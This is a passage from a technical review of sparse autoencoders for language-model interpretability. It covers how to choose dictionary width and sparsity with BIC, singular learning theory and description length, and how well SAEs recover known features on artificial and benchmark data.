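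It is also unclear which parameters BIC should count. An SAE's encoder computes the coefficients from the activation, so the calculation above counts only weights. Xing and colleagues also count the coefficients, which their method fits separately for each data point. If every active latent on every token counts as a parameter, allowing one more active latent per token improves BIC only if it removes at least about 3.5% of the unexplained variance. That would limit the number of active latents per token, but it still wouldn't limit the width much.

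### A corrected penalty from singular learning theory

Statisticians call a model singular if its parameters violate BIC's assumptions in the way that an SAE's do. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, argues that AIC, BIC and MDL are all unsuitable for such models, which include neural networks generally. For a singular model, the quantity that BIC approximates behaves as

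$$-\ln P(\text{data}\mid M)\approx nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\ln n$$

where $L_n(w_0)$ is the average loss at the best parameter setting. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ replaces $q/2$, half the number of parameters. It measures how quickly the model gets worse as its parameters move away from the best settings, including directions in which it doesn't get worse at all.

For example, a one-dimensional latent with encoder weight $a$ and decoder weight $b$ adds $abx$ to the reconstruction of an activation $x$. If there is no feature for it to represent, the best value of $ab$ is zero, so the best settings form two crossing lines, $a=0$ and $b=0$, instead of a point. BIC uses $q/2=1$ because there are two parameters, but Watanabe's formula gives $\lambda=1/2$. In Watanabe's example of a neural network with three parameters, $\lambda$ is 3/4, which is also half of BIC's value.

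Because $\lambda$ is never larger than $q/2$, the correction from singular learning theory cannot increase the penalty. It would therefore fix an error in BIC, but it would not give researchers a stronger reason to stop widening an SAE.

The coefficient is also hard to compute, since it depends on the unknown process that generated the data. Watanabe's criterion, WBIC, avoids this by averaging the loss over many parameter settings $w$, with greater weight on those that fit well:

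$$\text{WBIC}=\mathbb{E}_w^{\beta}\left[nL_n(w)\right],\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\ln n}$$

Estimating the learning coefficient of an SAE would mean sampling a space with tens or hundreds of millions of dimensions. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) presents an exact algorithm, but only for models with two parameters. The paper notes that the sampling methods for larger models have no guarantee of convergence, and that the theory still assumes independent data.

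No one seems to have published work that uses singular learning theory to choose an SAE's width. The closest work is on the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which stores features as the corners of regular polygons. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) found that the learning coefficients of these polygons help determine which arrangement is preferred as the amount of data grows. During training, the network moved from simple arrangements with high loss to complex ones with low loss. This work explains how a network comes to represent features, but it doesn't address how many latents researchers need to recover them.

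### Counting bits instead of parameters

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied MDL to SAEs in a way that does penalise width. They imagine sending activations to someone in two parts: the latent values for every token, and the decoder that turns those values back into activations. For each token, the first part has to specify which latents are active and how strongly. If the dictionary has $D$ latents and each strength takes $B$ bits, the description length is at most roughly

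$$\text{DL}\lesssim L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

The bit count excludes the decoder, because it is sent only once and its share of the total becomes negligible with enough tokens. Width still matters, since picking one latent from a longer list takes more bits.

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 coordinates of the activation directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they multiplied the formula's two terms, which should be added. The correct total is about 2,006 bits. The SAE still has the shortest description, although the comparison favours it because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while the alternatives are exact.

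Doubling this SAE's width adds one bit per active latent, or 65 bits per token. To make up for that, the wider SAE would have to reach the same accuracy with about three fewer active latents. Over a billion tokens, the extra bits add up to more than 100 times BIC's penalty for the new weights. Because MDL counts these bits for every token, it can limit width where BIC doesn't.

To choose an SAE this way, researchers fix an acceptable reconstruction error and train SAEs of various widths and sparsities that all achieve it. They then round the latent values as coarsely as the error allows, compute each SAE's description length, and keep the SAE with the shortest. Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, and wide SAEs with few active latents learned nearly whole digits. The SAE with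 the shortest description was between these extremes, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

This result is encouraging, but strokes seem right only because people already know how digits are drawn. For language models, Ayonrinde and colleagues report only the illustrative figures for GPT-2, not a search over widths. Researchers must also choose the acceptable error, and a stricter limit may lead to a different dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, object that the method can't select an L0 for a given width. Changing L0 also changes the reconstruction error, so the candidates are no longer comparable.

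### How many latents should be active?

Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice. They plot reconstruction error against L0 and judge an SAE design better if it has lower error at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features that are really active, and that an SAE learns the wrong directions if L0 is too low.

An example with two perpendicular features shows why. Suppose the first is active alone on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. All strengths are 1, and the SAE may use only one latent per input. A latent that points exactly along the first feature misses the second whenever both are active, so the average squared error is 0.4. Tilting the latent about 34° towards the second feature causes a small error on both kinds of input but lowers the average to 0.15. With two latents, the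 SAE can reduce the error to zero by using one for the first feature and the other for the sum of both, although neither latent then represents the second feature alone.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved more generally that when the SAE can activate fewer latents than some inputs have active features, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so the SAE moves away from it even if training starts there.

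They confirmed this with five perpendicular features, of which two were active on average. One feature tended to occur together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. Another SAE started from the correct dictionary but had an L0 of 1.8, and its latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first. If the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those latents picked up a negative component of it. In a language model, that could put a negative "Harry Potter" component into a latent for French poetry.

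The proof doesn't explain all of these results. It covers SAEs without biases, for which it predicts positive mixing whenever two features occur together. But in the experiments, uncorrelated features didn't mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with the opposite sign. The decoder bias might account for the difference, because it subtracts each feature's average contribution and leaves only deviations from that average.

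A larger test used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active at a time and random correlations between them:

| SAE's L0 | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed several features, with the worst damage to latents for common features |
| 11 | Every latent matched one true feature |
| 18 | Many latents were correct, but others mixed features |

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. The correct dictionary would therefore look worse than a wrong one on the usual plot of error against L0.

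Starting training with too low an L0 can also cause errors that remain after the L0 is raised. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with an L0 of 20 and gradually reduced it to 11, the SAE found the right features. When they started with 2 and raised it to 11, many latents remained wrong. Researchers who are unsure what L0 to start with therefore have reason to err on the high side.

With a real language model, nobody can count the active features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. If many latents have absorbed pieces of the same features, their directions will overlap. The measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the SAE's $m$ decoder directions:

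$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}|\cos(d_i,d_j)|$$

In the test with 50 features, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near 11 when the features were squeezed into 40 dimensions, which made them overlap.

In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. L0 values around that point also gave the best results on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a classifier can detect labelled properties of text from a few latents. Most SAEs in the public catalogue Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100. If the measure is right, many of the dictionaries researchers use mix features together.

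The measure is better at detecting an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, it hardly changed over a wide range of higher L0 values. Low overlap also doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct, since random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would overlap by only about 0.017 on average. The argument also assumes that true features are nearly perpendicular. If a model places related features in similar directions, the correct dictionary will have some overlap, and a different dictionary may have the lowest average. The agreement with sparse probing is independent evidence that a higher L0 is useful, but sparse probing covers only properties that people have labelled.

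The correct L0 may differ from latent to latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2B, the statistics suggested that some latents had become cleaner while others mixed more features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. BatchTopK SAEs apply one activation threshold to every latent after training. JumpReLU SAEs have a separate threshold for each latent, which may be why they did better on sparse probing when L0 was high.

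The advice to raise L0 conflicts with some of the evidence on repeatability. Gerasimov and colleagues found fewer stable latents in GPT-2 when they raised $k$ from 32 to 80, and Lim and colleagues found almost no agreement between their SAEs at $k=256$. However, those layers have 768 and 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 200 is a much smaller fraction of the dimensions in Gemma-2-2B than in either of them. Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds at the L0 values that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend would show whether the conflict is real. If it is, a lower L0 could make dictionaries more repeatable but their latents less accurate.

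### What changes as the dictionary grows

The right L0 depends on the width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the data with 50 features. On average, 7.6 of the 25 most common features were active at a time, and the overlap between latents was lowest when L0 was near 7.6 instead of 11.

Even at the best L0, the latents of these narrow SAEs contained components of the 25 features that had no latent of their own. Researchers call this hedging. If an SAE has a latent for "animal" but none for "bird", tilting the "animal" direction slightly towards "bird" reduces the error on birds by more than it adds on other animals, but the resulting latent represents neither concept accurately. Hedging should decrease as the dictionary grows, because more features get their own latents.

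Another problem with wider dictionaries is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a general one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for passages that encode readable text. Some splits reveal a distinction that the model may use, but others seem wasteful. For example, Bricken and colleagues also found dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts.

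Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length to separate the two cases. Suppose properties A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. An SAE can have a latent for each, or it can have three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The second option always has a lower L0, so a sparsity penalty favours it. Description length depends on how often the properties occur together. If they are independent, two latents take 0.94 bits per token and three take 0.95, so two latents give a slightly shorter description. If they occur together on 5% of tokens, two latents still take 0.94 bits but three take only 0.86, which justifies a separate latent for the combination.

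Feature absorption occurs when one concept implies another. Every bird is an animal, so an SAE with a latent for each would use both on every mention of a bird. It can instead add the "animal" direction to the "bird" latent and leave the "animal" latent silent on birds. The reconstruction is the same and L0 is lower. But anyone who uses the "animal" latent to find mentions of animals will miss the birds, and the latent's strongest examples won't show that birds are missing.

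Latents can also merge unrelated concepts. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents and use two for each object, such as "blue" and "square". A larger one could learn nine, one for every combination, and use one per object. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, even though the network has only six features.

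Minimizing description length (MDL) doesn't prevent this. Suppose all nine combinations are equally common and each latent is coded separately as active or inactive, as in Ayonrinde and colleagues' calculation. The six latents then take 5.5 bits per object and the nine combination latents take 4.5, so the shorter code uses the combinations. MDL can discourage some needless combinations, but the latents that give the shortest code aren't necessarily the features that the network represents.

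### Comparing SAEs of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether widening an SAE eventually yields canonical units, their term for a set of latents that is unique, complete and cannot be broken down further. To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, one at a time. They called a latent novel if inserting it improved the reconstruction, which meant it added information the smaller SAE lacked. They called it a reconstruction latent if inserting it made the reconstruction worse, which meant it duplicated information already there.

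Testing every combination would take too long, so similarity between latents served as a shortcut. In GPT-2, latents whose similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 usually improved the reconstruction, and more similar ones usually harmed it. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were novel compared with an SAE half its size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterpart in the smaller SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger SAE's.

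Leask and colleagues converted an SAE with 768 latents step by step into one with 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping groups of similar ones. Reconstruction improved on average at each step. Small SAEs therefore miss some information entirely and represent other information too coarsely.

Some of the novelty may come from the random seed instead of the width. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about a quarter of latents had no match in another run between GPT-2 SAEs of the same width. Inserting latents from a second SAE of the same size would show how much improvement a new seed alone provides. Width probably matters too, since about 43% of latents were novel between widths 768 and 1,536, although the two experiments used different layers and SAE designs.

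To test whether latents can be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and described each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 SAE as a combination of about four of these latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

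Most of these breakdowns are informative. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs similar in size to the meta-SAE. Replacing the parts with the nearest latents from such an SAE made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate.

But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining 45% may include information specific to Einstein, as one would expect if the model stores more about him than that he was a famous German scientist. The result shows that many latents in large SAEs share parts with others, but it doesn't show that those parts fully account for the latents.

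Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete list of indivisible units. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that works best for the task, but acknowledge that their methods don't show which width that is. Their experiments cover only two language models and no very large SAEs. They give strong evidence that none of the widths they tried produces a unique and complete list, but weaker evidence that no such list exists, because an SAE is trained to favor sparse combinations and could miss indivisible units as a result.

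### Could several sizes be right at once?

One reply is that no single dictionary size is correct. "Animal" and "bird" are both real concepts, and a model may use the general one for some predictions and the specific one for others. On this view, a small dictionary and a large one can both be correct at different levels of detail. Researchers should then look for a hierarchy that includes both levels and records how their concepts are related.

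The meta-SAE's parts resemble the latents of smaller SAEs, which gives this reply some support. If dictionaries of different sizes were arbitrary, we would have little reason to expect the large one to break down into pieces that resemble the small one. Matryoshka SAEs apply the idea by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

Description length also favours a hierarchy, though only slightly. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a code that first states whether "animal" is active and mentions "bird" only if it is. If 10% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, the options compare as follows:

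| How the dictionary represents animals and birds | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", coded separately | 0.15 | 0.755 |
| "Bird" and "other animal" | 0.10 | 0.573 |
| "Animal", then "bird" only for animals | 0.15 | 0.569 |

Absorption looks like a clear improvement under the ordinary code, but the hierarchical code removes that advantage while keeping a latent that is active for all animals. A sparsity penalty would still favour latents for "bird" and "other animal", because it depends only on how many latents are active. An SAE therefore needs a different structure or loss to learn the hierarchy.

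A simple tree may not be enough, because some latents call for a network of overlapping categories. The Einstein latent has parts that belong to science, Germany and fame, none of which is a narrower version of another, and "blue square" falls under both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues also found novel latents, such as "make sure", that may have no more general counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

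Even with a hierarchy, researchers have to choose the number of levels, the width of each level and how many latents may be active (the L0). The correct L0 also changes with the width. Interventions on the model could help with some of these choices. For example, if changing "animal" affects the model's predictions about birds and other animals, while changing "bird" affects only its predictions about birds, that is evidence that the model uses both levels.

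## When the true features are known, how many are found?

To test whether an SAE finds the true features, researchers train it on artificial activations. They choose a set of directions, decide how often and how strongly each is active, and add the active ones together to make each activation. They train the SAE on these sums alone, then compare its directions with the ones they chose. The results range from almost complete recovery to almost none, and much of the difference comes from how researchers make the data.

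### Small tests, and what agreement can reveal

Song and colleagues used 16 random directions in eight dimensions as the true features. They made 50,000 activations with three active features each and trained SAEs with 16 latents. TopK SAEs that used three latents per input reached a GT-MCC of 0.97. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty reached only 0.63. A random dictionary would score about 0.6, because in so few dimensions every direction has a fairly close neighbour. The ReLU SAEs had reached 0.72 earlier in training, so further training moved them away from the true features.

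PW-MCC, the agreement between runs, rose and fell with GT-MCC during training. A short calculation shows why, and also when the two can separate. Suppose that latents $a$ and $b$ from two runs both match a true feature $f$ with similarity $c$. If all directions have length 1, each latent is a mixture of the feature and an error perpendicular to it:

$$a=cf+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,e,\qquad b=cf+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,e'$$

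The similarity between the two latents is then

$$\langle a,b\rangle=c^2+(1-c^2)\langle e,e'\rangle$$

If the errors of the two runs are unrelated, the last term is about zero and the agreement is $c^2$. Latents with a similarity of 0.97 to the truth agree at 0.94, and latents with a similarity of 0.7 agree at 0.49. Agreement is lower than the similarity to the truth but rises with it. However, if both runs make the same error, the agreement is 1 no matter how wrong the latents are. The runs could share errors that come from the data instead of the seed, such as mixing features that often occur together.

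Spare latents lower agreement between runs further. In the earlier test with 160 latents for 80 features, a GT-MCC of 0.95 with unrelated errors would imply a PW-MCC of about 0.90, but the measured value was 0.77. For example, suppose there are two perpendicular features and each run has three latents. One run learns the first feature twice and the second once, and the other run does the reverse. Both runs have found both features, but one latent in each has no match in the other run, so the PW-MCC is 0.67.

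Both scores fall when there are too few latents. In Song and colleagues' test with 80 latents for 800 features, GT-MCC was only 0.75 and PW-MCC, as given earlier, was 0.60. These scores need to be compared with those of random directions. In a version of the test with 20 dimensions, GT-MCC was 0.74 and PW-MCC was 0.62, while random directions would score about 0.67 and 0.5. The SAEs had learned something about the features, but much less than an average similarity of 0.74 suggests.

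The same version shows that agreement can improve without any gain in correctness. When the 800 features were divided into 100 groups and each activation drew its features from a single group, agreement (PW-MCC) rose from 0.62 to 0.67, while correctness (GT-MCC) stayed at about 0.74.

### Why rare features are lost

Small tests may be too easy, because SAEs for language models usually have many times more latents than the layer has dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues therefore placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0, and looked for the latent closest to each true feature.

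When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because a strict limit on active latents for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they didn't test this. The result is surprising because the number of active features varied between inputs, and BatchTopK can adapt to that while TopK can't.

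In a second test, some features were far more common than others, as in real text. TopK now recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. All four explained 71% of the variance, so the about fivefold difference in recovery did not show up in that score.

The SAEs found the common features and missed the rare ones. The most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. The most common 9% of features accounted for about 59% of all activations, and the most common 43% accounted for almost 99%, so an SAE can miss the other 57% with little effect on its error.

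The SAE had a latent for every feature, so a shortage of latents can't be the reason here. But a latent may reduce the error more by representing a combination of common features than a single rare one. Two independent features that are each active on 5% of inputs occur together on 0.25%, about 800 times as often as the rarest feature. A latent for the pair lets the SAE represent both with one of its 20 active latents, which frees another for something else.

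Common features get an even larger share of the latents when there are too few to go around. In Song and colleagues' test of this case, a group's share grew roughly as its frequency to the power of 1.34, so a group twice as common as another received about 2.5 times as many latents.

### Why tests of the same design disagree

TopK can also fail when all features are equally common. Choi and colleagues used 768 dimensions, an average of 60 active features and between 3,072 and 12,288 features in total. They trained each SAE on a million activations for five passes. The table gives the average similarity between the true directions and their matched latents, along with the explained variance:

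| True features | ReLU: similarity | ReLU: explained variance | TopK: similarity | TopK: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

Random directions would score about 0.14, so the TopK SAEs found almost none of the true features in the largest test, though they still explained 40% of the variance. ReLU SAEs did better than TopK SAEs in that test, the reverse of the result in eight dimensions. Recovery fell further when some features were much more common than others. Choi and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to the data explains why some earlier studies reported success and others reported failure.

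The number of features can't be the whole explanation. Korznikov and colleagues' data had 32 features per dimension, compared with at most 16 here, and a larger share of features per dimension was active at once. TopK still recovered nearly all the features. Differences in training may matter as much as differences in the data.

The standard SAEs failed even though the data contained enough information to recover the features. Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a procedure that solves for the best sparse code of each activation separately during training. They also added corrections that keep strengths accurate and directions distinct. This method recovered the directions and strengths almost perfectly in all 16 combinations of dictionary size and frequency that they tried.

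Using a better encoder only after training helps much less. With 3,072 features, recomputing the codes of a trained TopK SAE raised the correlation between its latents' values and the true strengths from 0.86 to 0.95. With 12,288 features, the correlation stayed at 0.02 because the SAE's directions were wrong. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also identifies the dictionary as the main obstacle. But its own version of sparse coding failed too with 5,000 features, reaching a similarity of only about 0.25, so solving for each code separately isn't enough.

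An SAE that isn't sparse can fail even on a modest number of features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on 256 features in 64 dimensions to find out when an SAE merges a feature with another that never occurs without it. In 200 runs under ten settings, no SAE merged such a pair, but none recovered the whole dictionary. With a strict similarity cut-off of 0.95, the runs recovered 0.4% of features on average. The typical feature's best match had a similarity of 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings, compared with about 0.37 for random directions.

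Reconstruction was nearly perfect throughout. Training twice as long at one setting made no real difference, and none of 3,300 more runs with ordinary small-batch training achieved full recovery. Doubling the width to 512 latents helped most, but raised the share of features recovered only from 0.1% to 3.6%.

The L0 of these SAEs, the average number of latents active at once, suggests why. It ranged from 75 to 123, more than the 64 dimensions of the activations, even though only four to eight features were active at a time. With that many latents active, an SAE can reconstruct almost any activation using almost any dictionary. The result is strong evidence that an L1 penalty can fail to produce sparsity, but weaker evidence about SAEs that use few latents.

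### A benchmark with related features

In most of these tests, features occur independently of one another, unlike real concepts. For example, every mention of a golden retriever is also a mention of a dog. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) includes such relations. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time and frequencies from 40% down to 0.05%.

Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and at most one of a parent's four children can be active at once. A child also activates more strongly when its parent does. The benchmark also has random correlations across all the features. The features' directions overlap about as much as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

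They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents. At most a quarter of the features can then have a latent of their own. Besides GT-MCC, they measure how well each latent detects the feature closest to its direction. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is really active, recall $R$ is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, and the F1 score combines them:

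$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The benchmark's web page, Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, lists these results at an L0 of 25, the average number active among the 4,096 most common features:

| SAE design | F1 | GT-MCC | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

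The activations do contain the missing information. Simple linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features.

The matching-pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction and the worst F1. This design has no separate encoder. It picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it has used up its budget. Each step reduces the error, even if the chosen latent's feature is absent.

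After the SAE accounts for the features it has learned, the remainder comes mostly from features that have no latent. If this remainder points in an arbitrary direction, the closest of 4,096 random latents in 768 dimensions has a similarity to it of about 0.14, and subtracting that latent's contribution removes 2% of the remaining squared error. In 256 dimensions, the closest latent has a similarity of about 0.23 and removes 5%. Greater overlap between directions therefore gives the SAE more chances to reduce the error with the wrong latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw this pattern when they varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance but scored worse on F1 and GT-MCC, while the other designs explained less variance.

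This complicates the case for better encoders. A more flexible encoder can find codes that a single step misses, but it can also reduce the error in ways unrelated to the true features. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem when they solved for each code separately, but their artificial features had no hierarchy, and they didn't report results on this benchmark.

The right L0 also depends on the measure, because an L0 that gives accurate directions doesn't necessarily give the best detectors. Raising L0 increased recall but reduced precision. For BatchTopK, F1 was 0.82 at an L0 of 20 and 0.73 at 25, although 25 matches the most common features. GT-MCC was about 0.75 to 0.76 at both. Decode Research attributes the advantage of a lower L0 to feature absorption.

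An SAE with 4,096 latents can't reach a perfect GT-MCC. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes a decoder of this width, trained with the true feature strengths and no encoder, that scored only about 0.87, presumably because of the hedging that affects narrow SAEs. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model that ran the experiments largely on its own, found changes that raised the best SAE's F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and its GT-MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. The improved SAE detected features as well as the supervised classifiers did, although many of its directions still differed noticeably from the true ones.

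### Networks trained on a known task

Another kind of test uses activations from a real network instead of artificial ones. Researchers train the network on a task whose structure they know, then check whether an SAE finds that structure. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) used three languages defined by explicit rules: sequences of matched brackets, arithmetic expressions, and simple English sentences. They trained small two-block transformers that followed the rules more than 99% of the time, then trained SAEs on the output of each network's first block.

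TopK SAEs found latents that corresponded to variables in the rules. For brackets, one latent was active when the number of open brackets exceeded a threshold, and others had matching values on an opening bracket and the bracket that closed it. For arithmetic, one latent was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. For English, there were latents for every part of speech. SAEs with an L1 penalty consistently failed to find interpretable latents.

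The results depended heavily on details of training. When Menon and colleagues replaced the arithmetic network's activations with TopK reconstructions, 99.9% of its output was still valid if the SAE didn't rescale its data, but none was valid if the SAE rescaled both its inputs and its reconstructions. For brackets, even the best variant kept only 50% of the output valid.

Changing the latents also had little or no effect on the network's output. When Menon and colleagues set the latent for "one more expression needed" to zero, to its largest value and to the negative of that value, the network still wrote exactly as many expressions as each sequence required. Changing the latent for adjectives had almost no effect on the mix of words or the grammar of the output. The network may instead use other directions that also carry this information. A modified training method, which treats tokens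 from the same sequence as related examples, often produced latents that did affect the output, but Menon and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept.

Board games provide a longer list of known properties. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on language models that had been trained on records of chess and Othello games. The moves determine the position, so the researchers could check whether latents correspond to facts such as "there is a knight on f3". They also introduced p-annealing, which starts with an L1 penalty and gradually changes it into something closer to a count of active latents. This improved both the usual scores and the new board-based ones.

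Task variables are a less certain standard than artificial features, because a network can solve a task without representing it the way people do. An Othello network could represent "my piece" and "my opponent's piece" instead of black and white. An SAE that found those features would score badly against a list of black and white pieces, even though it had correctly recovered the features the network uses.

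### Do the results carry over to language models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a minimum standard. Its features are directions by construction, as SAEs assume, so an SAE that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. They also conclude that poor results can't all be due to language models representing concepts as something other than directions.

The second conclusion is better supported than the first. Artificial data can be harder than real activations in some respects. The benchmark's directions are almost random, whereas training can arrange a network's directions so that features that often occur together interfere less. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they overlap, so the benchmark may contain more interference than real activations do. An SAE could fail the benchmark and still recover much of a real model's structure.

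Success on artificial data is also limited evidence. Every artificial dataset is built from a list of features, so there is a true list to find. A language model may have no such list, if its concepts aren't single directions or if features are only a convenient description. In that case, recovering the list from artificial data shows that an SAE can solve a problem that doesn't arise in the language model.

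On both language models and the benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs detect properties well but reconstruct poorly, while matching-pursuit SAEs do the reverse. This suggests that the benchmark includes some of the difficulties SAEs face in language models, though data made in other ways might produce the same patterns. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cautions that the benchmark is only one artificial model and that its results may not hold for others. Even within the benchmark, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty went from the worst GT-MCC to the best when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary much more.

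Direct attempts to transfer improvements to real models have had mixed results. According to *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, the encoder that Claude found for the benchmark, which refines its answer over several steps, seems to break on language models at its original setting. At gentler settings, any benefit is hard to tell from noise. Choi and colleagues' method made SAEs more repeatable on two language models and two image models, but the average similarity between runs was 0.84, compared with nearly perfect recovery on artificial data. They suggest that real activations may contain more concepts, that the concepts' frequencies may be more uneven, or that the activations may not be sparse sums of directions. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

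## Would the usual scores reveal a failed search?

Since researchers can't compute GT-MCC for a real language model, they judge SAEs by substitute scores, and a new SAE design usually counts as an improvement if it raises them. SAEBench, the standard collection of such scores, includes these:

- Reconstruction scores include explained variance and a measure of how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation.
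- Automated interpretability scoring uses two language models. One reads passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. The other uses this description to predict which new passages activate the latent.
- Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to detect a labelled property of text, such as its language or a person's profession, from only a few latents.
- RAVEL tests edits. Researchers copy selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still states that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others.
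- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier for each of several related classes, such as four professions, and deletes the latents that matter most to one of them. The score is the damage to that classifier minus the average damage to the others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman. Researchers then delete the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the accuracy lost to the bias returns.

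These scores, like the similarity between two runs, mean little without a null baseline. Researchers have obtained one by setting up searches that must fail at least partly, either by freezing parts of SAEs at random values or by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, and compared them with three versions whose training was restricted. The frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value, so training can change only which inputs make a latent fire and how strongly it fires. In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what a latent responds to stay random, and training changes only the directions and the firing thresholds. The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only within about 37° of its starting value (a cosine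 similarity of at least 0.8).

The best constrained versions came close to fully trained SAEs. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL editing. However, these figures don't all come from the same version. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
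|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
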